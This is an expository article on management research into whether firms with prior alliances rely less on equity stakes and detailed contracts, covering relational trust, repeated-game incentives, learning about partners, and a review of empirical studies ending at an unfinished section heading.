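# Prior Alliances and Trust Between Firms as Substitutes for Equity Safeguards

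## Why firms in an alliance use equity, and what a shared past could change

An alliance is an agreement in which two or more independent firms pool resources for a shared purpose, such as developing a product or entering a foreign market. Because the firms remain separate, each comes to depend on work and information that its partners control. They can protect themselves by sharing ownership, by writing a detailed contract, or by relying on what they already know about each other. Since the 1990s, management scholars have debated whether firms that have worked together before need less shared ownership and less detailed contracts than firms that have not.

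An equity alliance adds ownership to the contract that partners in a contractual alliance rely on alone. One firm may buy a minority stake in the other, a block of shares too small to give it control. Or the partners may set up a joint venture, a new company that they own together to carry out the shared work. Sampson (2004), in *The Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances*, describes a range from the market, where firms deal at arm's length, to the single firm, where managers direct the work. A contract for pooled research lies near the market end, and a joint venture lies closer to the single firm.

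### What the partners risk

In September 2025 the chipmakers NVIDIA and Intel (2025) announced that they would jointly develop several generations of processors for data centres and personal computers, and that Nvidia would invest $5 billion in Intel's common stock. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in Intel* (2025) reported that Intel will build central processors for data centres, which Nvidia will install in its own AI systems and sell. The first product for personal computers will combine an Intel processor with Nvidia graphics. Liang's *Intel-Nvidia co-developed PC processor to reportedly debut at CES 2028* (2026) put its launch in the first quarter of 2028, more than two years after the announcement. Until then, each company has to judge the other's work without a finished PC chip.

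Opportunism means taking advantage of a partner, and joint research allows two main kinds. One is withholding effort, which economists call free riding. Intel could, hypothetically, put its best designers on the processors it sells alone and give the joint chip to a weaker team. The other is misusing a partner's technology. Intel engineers who learn how Nvidia's graphics processors work could apply that knowledge to a competing product, and Nvidia's engineers could do the same with Intel's designs.

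Sampson argues that contracts are poorly suited to protecting research because its main input is knowledge. A firm has trouble assessing how much knowledge its partner has contributed, and it cannot infer this from the results, which also depend on luck. A chip may be late because the partner made too little effort or because the problem was hard. The difficulty grows with the novelty of the work. Partners can specify the inputs and outputs of customised software far more easily than those of a next-generation integrated circuit. Even when neither partner cheats, a firm that fears its knowledge will leak may keep its best technology and most skilled people out of the alliance, which harms the joint work.

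Some chip developers accept these risks and use a contract anyway. Ramtron and Fujitsu did so when they developed ferroelectric technologies, which are used in memory chips that keep their data without power. According to Sampson, their agreement had each firm manage and staff the work at its own site. This arrangement allows quick decisions but works less well when the two sites have to change course together. Contracts can also partly align the partners' interests. In a separate alliance, Ramtron and the equipment maker ULVAC agreed to own equally any invention either firm made during the alliance, while each kept the technology it had brought.

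### What shared ownership adds

A joint venture goes further, starting with a board of directors on which the parent companies sit. When SICPA Industries and Flex Products formed a venture, they gave each side the same number of seats on its governing committee and required a unanimous vote on every task, so either parent could block a project it thought harmful.

Below the board, a joint venture has managers who answer to the venture. *The devil you know?*, a review of research on repeat partners (Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal, 2015), treats this hierarchy as the main difference between a joint venture and a contract, because it lets each parent supervise from day to day the resources it has put in. In one agreement that Sampson quotes, Parlex and Shanghai Radio Factory, which made flexible printed circuits together, had their venture appoint and pay its own general manager. In another,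 Sumitomo Metal Industries sent staff to its venture with Read-Rite, a maker of disk-drive parts, where they became the venture's employees. Sumitomo could call one back only with the consent of the employee and of the venture's president. Such a clause prevents a parent from taking back its best engineers without consent when its own projects run late.

Ownership also gives each parent a claim on what the venture earns, so a parent that cheats bears part of the loss it causes. Suppose a firm could save $10 million by keeping its best engineers for itself, and that the venture would lose $16 million as a result. The firm would gain the full $10 million if it had no share in the venture, but only $2 million if it owned half, because it would bear $8 million of the loss. A shared claim therefore weakens the temptation to withhold effort but often does not remove it.

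The capital that each side has sunk into the venture can make up the difference. If the injured partner would respond by closing the venture, and the cheating firm would then lose a further $5 million for good, the $2 million gain becomes a $3 million loss. Chief Executive's *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly* compares the position to nuclear deterrence, with each side holding the other's investment hostage against a breach or poor performance. The threat works only if somebody notices the misconduct, so the capital's value as a deterrent depends partly on the board and the managers.

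A minority stake supplies these protections less reliably. Devarakonda and Reuer point out in *Safeguarding from the Sharks* that a firm that buys into its partner may not get a seat on the partner's board. In the biopharmaceutical partnerships they studied, investors were less likely to get a seat if they could use the partner's knowledge themselves, and less likely still if the partner had especially valuable technology at risk. A board seat helps an investor monitor its partner, but what the investor learns there may also help it take the partner's technology. Terms vary even within one field. Robinson and Stuart examined 126 contracts for early-stage genomics research and found that alliances with private companies often involved convertible preferred shares but only sometimes board seats.

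It is hard to tell from outside how far Nvidia's stake in Intel serves as a safeguard and how far it is simply an investment. The stake is a claim on Intel's business as a whole, not on the joint chips. It gives Nvidia a reason not to damage Intel, but Intel has no matching share in Nvidia. TechSpot's *Nvidia's $5 billion Intel bet is now worth nearly $25 billion* (2026) reported that the shares Nvidia bought had gained nearly fivefold within a year, and a return of that size makes the stake's purpose harder to judge. The same doubt applies to any study that treats every equity link as protection against a partner.

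### What shared ownership costs

According to Sampson, a joint venture costs far more to set up, negotiate and administer than a contract for pooled research. The partners must agree on a board and a division of shares, and senior people must then spend time governing the new company. Decisions are slower because the parents must agree before the venture can adjust. Bureaucratic controls may also discourage the more inventive staff, and office politics can determine which projects are kept.

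Equity also complicates leaving an alliance. Ariño and Reuer (2004), in *Alliance Contractual Design*, list what partners in an equity alliance usually have to settle about disposing of shares: how much notice a seller must give, whether the other partner has a right to buy first, how to value the shares, and whether an outsider may acquire them. Partners in a contractual alliance still need terms for ending it and for dividing people and intellectual property, but they have no jointly owned company to sell or dissolve.

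Sampson tried to measure what firms lose by choosing the wrong form of alliance. The study covered 464 research alliances in the telecommunications equipment industry that began between 1991 and 1993, and used patents to measure the partners' innovation afterwards. Alliances whose form suited their risk of opportunism brought an estimated 138% more benefit on average than those whose form did not. Using a joint venture where the risk was low did more damage than using a contract where it was high, and Sampson concluded that a contract is more efficient in all but the most extreme cases. Sampson could not observe the risk directly, so the estimate depends on inferring it from features that predict the choice of a joint venture, such as the number of partners and the breadth of the technology. Even so, the finding gives firms a reason to avoid equity when they can do without it.

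### The claim about prior ties

A prior tie, meaning an earlier alliance between the same two firms, could reduce the need for equity. The costs of a joint venture's bureaucracy are roughly fixed, while the losses from opportunism vary with the alliance, so a joint venture is worth having only above some level of risk. If a shared past lowers the risk below that level, a contract is enough, even where strangers would need a joint venture. The management scholar Ranjay Gulati reported in 1995 that past partners were less likely to form equity ventures, though later results are mixed. Scholars also disagree about whether the cause is trust, the prospect of future business or accumulated knowledge.

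The literature often conflates the claim that past partners use less equity with the claim that they write looser contracts, which specify tasks, deadlines, rights, contingencies and penalties less fully. Gulati and Sytch (2008), in *Does Familiarity Breed Trust?*, cite the 1995 article as evidence that familiar firms use "looser contracts", but that article examined whether an alliance involved equity, not how detailed its contract was.

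Ariño and Reuer insist on distinguishing an alliance's use of equity from the detail of its contract, and the figures they collect support them. In a sample of 91 alliances across several industries, they compared how often contracts included eight types of provision, such as confidentiality and arbitration clauses. Only one type differed significantly in frequency between equity and contractual alliances: 82% of the equity contracts gave a partner the right to audit records, against 26% of the others. A study of 66 German telecommunications alliances found the same pattern, with auditing rights in 44% of equity contracts and 11% of the others. Whether two firms have a joint venture is therefore a rather weak guide to how detailed their contract is.

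The two claims could even conflict. Partners in a joint venture can leave many points open because they have a board to settle them later. If the same firms drop the venture and rely on a contract, they lose the board and may have to write more down. Their history may also make the contract easier to write, since they know what tends to go wrong and can reuse clauses they have already agreed on. But if they expect each other to act fairly, they may not feel the need to write more down. Ariño and Reuer set out both possibilities. Deciding between them requires evidence from contracts, not just a finding that past partners use less equity.

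### Counting prior ties and inferring trust

Researchers usually measure prior ties by searching databases of alliance announcements for earlier alliances between the same two firms. They record either the number of earlier alliances or whether there were any. One widely used source, the Securities Data Company database, draws on regulatory filings, trade journals and news reports. Sampson, who used it, notes that its coverage is incomplete because firms have no duty to report their alliances. The database also describes each alliance only as it stood at the start, so two firms that parted on bad terms can have the same count as two that worked together happily.

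Many studies treat the count of past deals as a measure of trust. Gulati and Sytch take trust between firms to be the expectation that another organisation will meet its obligations, behave predictably and deal fairly even when it has the chance to do otherwise. A count of past deals is at best indirect evidence of that expectation. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal note that firms sometimes return to an old partner out of inertia, or to save the cost of searching for a new one. *Interorganizational Trust* (Zaheer and Harris, 2006) reports studies in which neither the existence nor the length of prior relations was connected with trust.

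Zaheer and Harris warn against treating a firm as if it were a person. They describe trust between organisations as an attitude that the members of one organisation collectively hold towards the other. Much of this trust grows out of dealings between the managers who handle the relationship. If those managers leave, some of the trust may go with them, even though the database still shows the prior alliance.

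Even when a shared past produces trust, it matters what the firms trust each other to do. Goodwill trust is a firm's expectation that its partner will not exploit its weaknesses. Competence trust is the expectation that the partner has the skills to do its part. A firm can have one kind of trust in a partner without the other. Zaheer and Harris cite work on partnerships between architects and contractors in which goodwill trust arose from personal relationships, whereas competence trust could come from a firm's general reputation.

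This distinction matters for the choice of safeguards. Suppose a chip designer has learned from an earlier alliance that its partner's engineers are excellent. It may feel able to leave technical milestones out of the next contract. But it has learned nothing about whether the partner would copy its designs, which excellent engineers are better able to do than mediocre ones. Only confidence in the partner's goodwill would justify giving up a board seat meant to prevent misuse. A database counts the earlier alliance as one prior tie whether the firms came away confident in each other's goodwill, in each other's competence, or in neither.

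## Three theories of why past partners might need less protection

After two firms finish an alliance, they may have a sense of obligation to each other, the prospect of more business, or better information. Any of these could lead them to do without a joint venture or write a shorter contract next time, and scholars have built a separate theory on each. The theories differ most on when a firm should stop relying on its history with a partner, for example if the partner is about to leave the market.

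### Relational trust

Relational trust is the expectation that a partner will act fairly, based on the relationship and its norms and not only on a calculation of the partner's interests. Much of the case for it starts with *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), a study of how businesses dealt with each other in practice. The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Most of the companies were manufacturers with plants in Wisconsin.

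These companies usually agreed on what the seller would deliver and at what price. They planned less often for late or faulty delivery, and they cared least about whether a court would enforce the deal. One packaging manufacturer audited a sample of its orders and found that in 1953 it had failed to settle terms or form a binding contract in 75% of them, even though packaging printed with a customer's design could not be salvaged. The law entitled a seller to its expenses and lost profit if a buyer cancelled an order, but all ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel.

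Macaulay attributed this partly to two widely accepted norms, that a firm keeps its commitments and that it stands behind its product. Personal ties reinforced these norms, and an obligation between two people could change what a whole firm did. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 5 to 25 years. When a delivery went wrong, the salesman had to face the customer, so he put pressure on the production staff responsible.

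Some of the businessmen also thought a detailed contract could do harm. They expected a partner bound by one to do only what its wording required, and they saw a demand for one as a sign of distrust. If they were right, trust and contractual detail are substitutes, meaning that one reduces the use or value of the other. Past partners would then have a reason to avoid extra clauses even if they cost nothing to write.

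In 1985 the sociologist Mark Granovetter put the idea more generally, arguing that social relations do more to produce trust in economic life than institutional arrangements or a general morality. The economist Oliver Williamson quotes this claim to dispute it in *Opportunism and its Critics* (1993). Applied to alliances, Granovetter's claim would mean that a board of directors adds little where managers and engineers on both sides already hold each other to a standard of conduct. The benefit would also be specific to a pair of firms and the people who connect them, so a firm that is trustworthy towards an old partner could still be ruthless towards a new one.

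Macaulay's interviews are weaker evidence for research alliances than for ordinary trade. Most of the products could be tested on arrival, and a buyer could often order the same item from two suppliers. A firm in a research alliance has no such test of its partner's effort. The article's closest example to an alliance, a rubber company's agreement to give technical assistance to a Japanese firm, had 88 provisions on 17 pages. Macaulay found that firms planned carefully when the work was complex or a default could do great damage, as is the case in much joint research.

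The interviews also don't establish why people behaved well. One purchasing agent said that nobody reads out contract clauses "if you ever want to do business again", and added that "one must behave decently". Macaulay reported both motives, future orders and a norm of decency, without trying to separate them, so the interviews support a theory in which trust plays no part.

### The prospect of future business

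A relational contract is an informal agreement that both sides keep because they value their future dealings. Malcomson (2010), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, traces the economic idea to Telser (1980) and Klein and Leffler (1981). A buyer who receives poor quality can go elsewhere next time. A supplier that expects to profit from further orders therefore has a reason to deliver what the buyer wants, even if no court could judge the quality. A supplier that only breaks even lacks this reason, because it loses nothing when the customer leaves. Even a profitable supplier will not spend more on keeping the customer than the future profit is worth.

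Calculative trust is a firm's expectation that its partner will act fairly because the partner would lose more than it gained by cheating. The firm needs to know its partner's interests, but it does not need to think well of the partner.

Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, state the condition precisely. Suppose a firm earns C a year while both sides cooperate. If it cheats, it earns a larger amount, D, for one year, but its partner then stops cooperating and it earns only P, which is less than C, in every later year. The one-off gain from cheating is g = D − C, and the yearly value of cooperating is v = C − P. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one dollar that the firm expects a year from now. Cheating brings g at once and costs v in every following year. Those losses are worth dv for next year, d²v for the year after, and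 so on, which adds up to dv/(1 − d). The firm therefore cooperates if

dv/(1 − d) ≥ g.

In an alliance where d is 0.75, v is $10 million and g is $40 million, the future losses are worth 7.5 + 5.6 + 4.2 and so on, or $30 million in all. That is less than the $40 million the firm could gain by cheating, so it cheats. Its partner can foresee this and will want a safeguard. If shared ownership halves the gain from cheating to $20 million, the firm cooperates.

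A concurrent tie, meaning another ongoing alliance between the same two firms, can also deter cheating without equity. Suppose it is worth $5 million a year to the firm, and the partner would end both alliances if the firm cheated in one. The yearly value at risk rises to $15 million and the future losses to $45 million, which exceeds the $40 million gain from cheating. Ryall and Sampson (2006), in *Do Prior Alliances Influence Alliance Contract Structure?*, call such an alliance a "mutual hostage", since each side can retaliate in one project for misconduct in the other. But the firm might cheat in both alliances at once, so in this example the deterrent works only if cheating in the second would bring in no more than an extra $5 million.

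A finished alliance adds nothing to the left side of the condition, which counts only future business. If only this calculation mattered, two firms with five completed projects and none to come would need the same safeguards as strangers. Past alliances could still matter indirectly. In an early draft, *Formal and Informal Governance in Technology Alliance Contracts* (2002), Ryall and Sampson note that they may show how much a firm expects to gain from dealing with that partner again. If the firms in the example learned from earlier work that cooperating was worth $14 million a year rather than $10 million, the future losses would come to $42 million and they could manage without equity.

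The discount factor, d, falls with impatience and also with the chance that the relationship will end, because a firm cannot lose business that it would not have had anyway. At an interest rate of 5%, a d of 0.75 corresponds to about a 21% chance each year that the relationship ends. The example would work without equity if d were 0.8 or higher. It could not work without equity if both sides knew that the current project was their last, since d would then be zero. Ryall and Sampson therefore treat an alliance contract with no end date as a sign of stronger informal protection than one that ends on a fixed date.

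Future business also deters cheating only if the partner is likely to notice it. Malcomson's version of the condition includes the probability that a buyer checks the quality of what it receives. If the partner in the example would detect cheating only half the time, the expected future loss with the concurrent tie falls from $45 million to $22.5 million, well below the $40 million gain. Detection may well be that unreliable in joint research, and a joint venture's board and managers could improve it. Equity and future business would then be complements, each raising the value of the other, and firms with a lot of future business might have more reason to pay for a board. Gibbons and Henderson cite work by George Baker, Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, among others, on how informal agreements and formal arrangements combine.

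Malcomson illustrates the limits of such agreements with General Motors and Fisher Body, which made car bodies. In 1919 the two companies agreed that Fisher would supply GM for ten years at its variable cost plus 17.6%. This worked well until 1924. By then GM's orders had grown so much that the mark-up had become a burden, and Fisher refused to invest in a plant next to GM's Buick assembly works in Flint. GM took Fisher over. Klein argues that the new plants required too large an investment for the informal agreement to hold, so ownership had to replace it. Other scholars dispute this account. If Klein is right, five good years did little to protect the two companies once larger investments were needed.

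Gibbons and Henderson describe how even firms that behave rationally throughout can have a long clean record in an alliance that would collapse under somewhat greater pressure. The gain from cheating may vary from year to year, and firms may cooperate knowing that an unusually large temptation would end the arrangement. Their record stays clean until that temptation arrives.

### Whether calculated reliance is trust

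Williamson argues that calling this kind of reliance "trust" only causes confusion. His theory starts from the risk of opportunism, although he does not think most people cheat most of the time. Safeguards protect the honest majority from a determined minority, and a firm that wants good conduct should make cheating unattractive rather than just hope for it.

Williamson illustrates this with the price a supplier charges. A supplier of a standard product takes no special risk and needs no safeguard. A supplier that has to invest in equipment for one customer does take a risk, so it charges a higher price, which it lowers if the customer offers some protection. Other scholars would say the protected deal involves high trust. Williamson calls it a credible commitment, a promise backed by a safeguard, and says that "calculated trust is a contradiction in terms".

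Williamson's companion article, *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993), applies the argument to a bank loan. A shipowner who needed money to pay an Amsterdam shipyard for repairs telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London, which lent £200,000 without a contract. The sociologist James Coleman had presented the loan as a case of trust. Williamson replied that Hambros made the loan because it knew the shipowner better than other lenders did and had the best prospect of future business. Knowledge of the partner and the prospect of future business are also the two alternatives to relational trust as explanations of why past partners use fewer safeguards.

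The philosopher Marc Cohen, in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents* (2014), agrees that the word "trust" adds nothing if trust is only a favourable bet. But he separates what trust is from a firm's reasons for it. On his definition, a firm trusts a partner when it relies on the partner's commitment and gives up the means to compel performance, even if it decided to do so after weighing the likely profit. Suppose two chip designers each drop an audit clause, one because its partner would lose too much by cheating and the other because its partner has promised to report its costs honestly. Only the second trusts in Cohen's sense, although an observer would see the same contract in both cases. James (2014), in *You can have your trust and calculativeness, too*, similarly argues that a firm can calculate before it trusts and still be vulnerable afterwards.

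A different objection is that firms may be unable to calculate in Williamson's sense, which requires knowing the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The sociologist Lucien Karpik doubts that real exchanges meet these conditions and argues that Williamson confuses calculation with judgement. Guido Möllering, who reviewed two decades of this debate with a citation analysis of 432 articles, also treats uncertainty without known probabilities as a central issue. The objection is especially strong for research alliances. Firms developing a new memory chip cannot reliably estimate g, because the value of the technology a partner might take depends on whether the chip works.

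Calculation and trust may also grow together. Ryall and Sampson quote Granovetter's observation that a continuing relationship gives each side an economic reason to behave well and often takes on a social content that brings strong expectations of trust. Engineers who began to share data because their employers wanted a second contract may feel bound, after three years, to warn each other of problems. Their firms would then have both more future business to lose and a stronger sense of obligation, and a study that found them using less equity could not show which was the cause. Cohen claims only that a firm can have calculated reasons for trust, so his argument does not depend on calculation turning into trust over time.

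In a comment on Williamson that Karpik quotes, the legal scholar Richard Craswell points out that people may sincerely believe they are not calculating. If they always do what a calculating person would do, calculation, the simpler theory, still explains their behaviour. Evidence for relational trust must therefore come from cases where trust and calculation would lead to different behaviour. The clearest would be a partner that deals fairly when it has nothing more to gain.

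Macaulay describes a situation roughly like this. The contract disputes that firms most often fought through to the appeal courts were over a manufacturer's termination of a dealer's franchise. Once the manufacturer had ended the relationship, personal ties and hopes of future business did little to keep the dealer from suing. The calculative theory predicts this, but the example is not a clean test of it. The termination may have destroyed the dealer's goodwill as well as the future orders, and a dealer who sues is not necessarily taking unfair advantage of anyone.

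### Learning about the partner

The learning effect is the change in governance that comes from knowing more about the partner, the task or how to draft contracts. It requires no bond between the firms and no further business after the next deal. A firm may drop a safeguard simply because it has learned that it does not need one with this partner.

Malcomson reports an example from Banri Asanuma's study of Japanese manufacturers. Ordinary subcontractors made parts to the manufacturer's drawings, but those that had proved responsible could design parts themselves, subject to the manufacturer's approval. These trusted subcontractors also expected more orders, which may partly explain their good conduct.

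A simplified case makes the effect of information alone easier to see. Suppose 70 of every 100 possible partners are reliable and always behave well. The other 30 are unreliable and behave well half the time, with each alliance independent of the last. A firm that risks $100 million with a stranger then faces a 15% chance of misconduct. If misconduct would cost it the whole $100 million, its expected loss is $15 million, so it would be worth paying $8 million for equity that prevented the loss entirely.

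Now the firm works with the same partner three times without trouble. Of the original 100 partners, all 70 reliable ones but only about 4 of the 30 unreliable ones would have a clean record at that point. The probability that this partner is reliable therefore rises to about 95%, and the expected loss falls to about $2.5 million.

| Clean alliances so far | Probability that the partner is reliable | Expected loss ($ million) | Is equity worth $8 million? |
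|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 15.0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.82 | 8.8 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | 4.8 | No |
| 3 | 0.95 | 2.5 | No |

The firm drops equity after the second clean alliance. It has no affection for the partner, and it would make the same choice if it knew the next alliance would be the last. Whether dropping equity saves money depends on the size of the project. If the next project put $400 million at stake, the expected loss would be about $10 million even after three clean alliances, and equity at the same price would again be worth having.

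The result also depends on how the earlier alliances went. A single case of misconduct would show that the partner was unreliable and raise the expected loss to $50 million. Even a clean record may mean little if the earlier alliances were joint ventures whose boards would have stopped any partner from cheating. Reliable and unreliable partners would then have behaved alike, and the probability would remain at 70%. A firm learns most about a partner that could have cheated and did not. However, an unreliable partner might behave well while the stakes are small in order to cheat on a larger project later.

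Partners also learn what they have promised each other. Gibbons and Henderson call understanding these promises the problem of clarity, and distinguish it from credibility, which is whether the other side will keep its word. When one party to an informal agreement does something unexpected, the other may not know whether its partner misunderstood the agreement or is taking advantage. Two firms that have already argued over what counts as a "reasonable" share of engineering time are less likely to mistake an honest difference for cheating. This learning makes a relational contract easier to keep, so the mechanisms in the second and third theories can reinforce each other.

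### Learning to write the contract

Ryall and Sampson argue that a shared past lowers both the benefit of each additional contract clause and the cost of writing it. Contracts between past partners may therefore be more or less detailed, depending on which falls further.

Consider four possible clauses that would prevent expected losses of $12,000, $9,000, $6,000 and $3,000, and suppose that each costs $8,000 to negotiate and draft. Strangers write the first two, because only those save more than they cost. Four situations are then possible:

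- **Neither trust nor learning.** The firms write two clauses.
- **Trust halves every loss.** The largest saving is now $6,000, so they write none.
- **Learning halves the drafting cost.** At $4,000 a clause, they write three.
- **Both together.** The two most valuable clauses save $6,000 and $4,500 and cost $4,000 each, so the firms write two.

With both effects at work, old partners and strangers sign contracts with the same number of clauses, but a shared history has cut the combined cost of drafting and remaining losses from $25,000 to $12,500. A researcher who only counted clauses would miss this saving, so finding no change in contractual detail is weak evidence against either effect.

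Legal clauses, such as penalties and audit rights, deal mainly with bad conduct. Technical clauses, such as specifications and timetables, also prevent honest mistakes, which trust does not reduce. Macaulay found that a detailed contract could help people within a large company communicate, because a production manager who had not taken part in the negotiations needed to know what to make. Suppose the $12,000 clause above is a penalty for misusing technology, and the $9,000 clause is a testing schedule that prevents misunderstandings. If trust halves only the losses from misconduct, the firms drop the penalty and keep the schedule.

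Drafting skill also carries over to new partners. A company that has negotiated 20 alliances with other firms should find the next contract easier to write, but it has learned little about whether its new partner will cheat. One way to separate the two effects is therefore to compare earlier alliances with the same partner to earlier alliances with other firms. Another is to compare finished alliances with ongoing ones. In the contracts that Ryall and Sampson examined, these had opposite associations with contractual detail.

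### Where the theories disagree

The three theories differ most in their predictions for a relationship that is about to end. A firm that relies on the prospect of future business should restore its safeguards before the last project, since its partner will soon have no future business to lose. A firm that relies on relational trust can leave them off if the sense of obligation lasts after the commercial interest ends. What a firm has learned about its partner's character still holds, unless the partner behaved well only to win the next contract. All three mechanisms can operate in the same alliance, so the predictions below describe the effect of each one alone.

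| | Relational trust | Future business | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior tie with the same partner, now finished | Less equity and looser contracts, if it left goodwill and the same people remain | No effect, unless it points to more business ahead | Less equity if the partner could have cheated and did not; contracts cheaper to write |
| Concurrent tie with the same partner | Less equity and looser contracts, as staff still work together | Less equity and looser contracts, as cheating endangers both alliances | Some effect, but the partner's full record is not yet known |
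| Alliances with other partners | Little effect | Little effect, unless news of cheating would spread | More detailed contracts, but no knowledge of this partner's character |
| Legal clauses | Fewer | Fewer, if the future is valuable enough and cheating is visible | Fewer after good conduct, but cheaper to write, so the total could go either way |
| Technical clauses | Little change | Little change, as both sides must know what counts as cheating | More |
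| Relationship about to end | Safeguards can stay low | Safeguards must return | Safeguards can stay low, unless good conduct depended on future business |

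## Evidence from alliance databases on whether past partners use less equity

Under all three theories, past partners could use less equity than strangers. Researchers have tested this mainly with alliance databases. The best-known test, by Gulati, supports the claim, but most later studies found either no clear difference or more equity among past partners.

### Gulati's original result

In the early 1990s, scholars usually explained the form of an alliance by the risks of the work it involved. Gulati thought this approach treated each alliance as a separate deal and so ignored what two firms come to expect of each other over several alliances. In the 1995 article, Gulati argued that repeated alliances create trust and that this trust reduces the need for equity.

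The data covered about 2,400 alliances that American, European and Japanese firms formed between 1970 and 1989 in biopharmaceuticals, new materials and automobiles. Gulati analysed them with a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of an alliance multiplies the odds that it involves equity. The odds are the probability that an alliance involves equity divided by the probability that it does not. If a prior tie cut these odds by a third, for example, an alliance with a 50% chance of involving equity would instead have a 40% chance, and one with a 10% chance would have about a 7% chance. The same estimate can therefore mean that prior ties change many decisions in an industry where equity is common but very few where it is rare.

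Gulati found strong evidence that repeated alliances between the same partners were less likely to involve equity. Alliances with shared research were more likely to involve it, as one would expect if firms use ownership to stop their knowledge from leaking. This second finding makes it more plausible that past partners used less equity because they worried less about each other's conduct.

Even the research result does not hold everywhere. In a sample of 1,344 alliances worldwide, Sandonís and co-authors found that research alliances were more likely to be contracts than joint ventures, especially in technologically sophisticated industries. If firms often choose contracts for their riskiest work, the form of an alliance is a poor guide to how much they fear opportunism.

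Gulati and Harbir Singh tested the question again in 1998 with a model that separated joint ventures, minority stakes and contracts. Past partners were again less likely to form joint ventures. But the data came from the same database as the 1995 article, so the result is not independent confirmation.

Gulati and Singh also treated joint ventures as a way to coordinate complicated work. Two firms that have already learned to coordinate might therefore do without a joint venture even if they trust each other no more than before.

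### The later record

Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal list 17 studies of prior ties and equity, including two by Gulati. Santoro and McGill (2005) and Filson and Morales (2006), both using biotechnology data, agreed with Gulati that past partners used less equity. Reuer and Ariño (2002), Colombo (2003) and Kuittinen and colleagues (2009) found that past partners used more.

Nine studies found no clear overall difference in equity use between past partners and new ones: García-Canal (1996), Oxley (1999), Casciaro (2003), Oxley and Sampson (2004), Sampson (2004), Globerman and Nielsen (2007), Pateli and Lioukas (2011), Phene and Tallman (2012), and Nigro and colleagues (2012). The remaining study, *Relaciones previas y forma contractual de las alianzas tecnológicas* by García Canal, Valdés Llaneza and Sánchez Lorda, found that whether past partners used less equity depended on the form of their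 earlier alliance.

| Study | Alliances studied | Use of equity by past partners |
|---|---|---|
| Gulati (1995) | About 2,400 in biopharmaceuticals, new materials and automobiles | Less |
| Gulati and Singh (1998) | The same data | Less |
| Santoro and McGill (2005) | 642 in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals | Less |
| Filson and Morales (2006) | 4,344 in biotechnology | Less |
| García-Canal (1996) | 663 with at least one Spanish firm | No clear difference |
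| Oxley (1999) | 727 between a US firm and a foreign one | No clear difference |
| Casciaro (2003) | 719 in US telecommunications, entertainment and computing | No clear difference |
| Oxley and Sampson (2004) | 208 international research alliances in electronics and telecommunications equipment | No clear difference |
| Sampson (2004) | 232 research alliances | No clear difference |
| Globerman and Nielsen (2007) | 120 involving Danish firms | No clear difference |
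| Pateli and Lioukas (2011) | 122 with at least one Greek partner | No clear difference overall, more in innovation alliances |
| Phene and Tallman (2012) | 2,552 in biotechnology | No clear difference |
| Nigro and colleagues (2012) | Biopharmaceutical alliances | No clear difference |
| Reuer and Ariño (2002) | 71 with at least one Spanish firm | More |
| Colombo (2003) | 271 among 67 of the world's largest information technology firms | More |
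| Kuittinen and colleagues (2009) | 1,918 of 12 information and communication technology companies | More |
| García Canal and colleagues | 2,456 technology alliances of European firms | Less after contracts, more after joint ventures |

The review is inconsistent about Casciaro's result. Its table reports no significant effect, but its text lists the study among those that found that past partners use more equity. The table is more likely to be right, because García Canal and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the review, also report no effect.

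Tallying the studies' results can mislead, because a small study may miss a real difference. Suppose strangers used equity in 40% of their alliances and past partners in 30%, and one alliance in five was between past partners. With 208 alliances, as in Oxley and Sampson's study, a researcher would detect this difference at the usual significance level only about a quarter of the time. With 2,552, as in Phene and Tallman's, the researcher would almost always detect it.

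Sample size doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though. Among the largest studies, Filson and Morales found less equity, Phene and Tallman found no clear difference, and Kuittinen and colleagues found more. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal suggest a meta-analysis, which would combine the estimates and give more weight to the more precise ones. It would also have to account for differences in what the studies measured. Most compared joint ventures with contracts, but Filson and Morales looked at equity links in general, and Santoro and McGill ranked several forms of alliance on a scale.

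### Firms repeat the form they used before

García Canal and colleagues argue that partners develop routines suited to the form of their alliance. In a joint venture, they work together through a board and a management hierarchy. Under a contract, they rely more on liaison staff and informal decisions. Engineers used to taking disagreements to a venture's general manager would have no such manager to turn to under a contract. Firms therefore have a reason to keep the form they know.

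One study examined alliances for research or technology transfer that European Union firms formed in the 1990s. It included only alliances between two firms, because it is hard to say what counts as a prior tie when a third firm joins. Two firms were more likely to form a joint venture if they had formed one together before, and less likely if they had previously used a contract.

Frankort and Hagedoorn (2017), in *Characteristics of innovation-driven interfirm alliances, 1957-2006*, report the same pattern in a much larger database. It covers 14,377 research and technology alliances over fifty years, 22.5% of which involved equity in a jointly owned company. They separately counted contractual and equity alliances between the same partners, and took the logarithm of each count so that each additional alliance mattered less than the one before. The table converts their estimates into percentage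 points.

| Earlier alliances between the partners | Change in the probability of equity |
|---|---|
| One contractual | −3.3 points |
| Three contractual | −6.5 points |
| One equity | +3.6 points |
| Three equity | +7.2 points |
| One of each | +0.3 points |

These effects are modest. In the same model, an alliance between firms from different countries was 13 percentage points more likely to involve equity than a domestic one, a difference about four times as large as that associated with one earlier contract.

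The two kinds of prior tie also have opposite effects of similar size, so the result of counting them together depends on the mix. If 20% of past ties involved equity, these estimates imply that one prior tie would lower the probability of equity by about 1.9 percentage points on average. If 80% did, it would raise the probability by about 2.2 points. At about 47%, the average effect would be zero, even though the form of the earlier alliance still mattered.

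Relational trust alone does not explain this pattern, because a successful joint venture should then reduce the need for equity much as a successful contract does. Learning about the partner explains it better, since good conduct under a watchful board reveals less about a partner than good conduct under a contract. But this explains only why a past joint venture might fail to reduce the use of equity, not why it would increase it.

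Routines explain the increase, but so does a lasting need for joint ownership. Two chemical companies might need a jointly owned company whenever they build a plant together, whatever their habits. Frankort and Hagedoorn partly allowed for this by including how often the firms used equity in their other alliances. Firms that had always used equity elsewhere were 34 percentage points more likely to use it than firms that never had. The effects of past ties remained after this adjustment, but the adjustment cannot rule out that something about a particular pair's work made equity useful each time.

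### Industry and period

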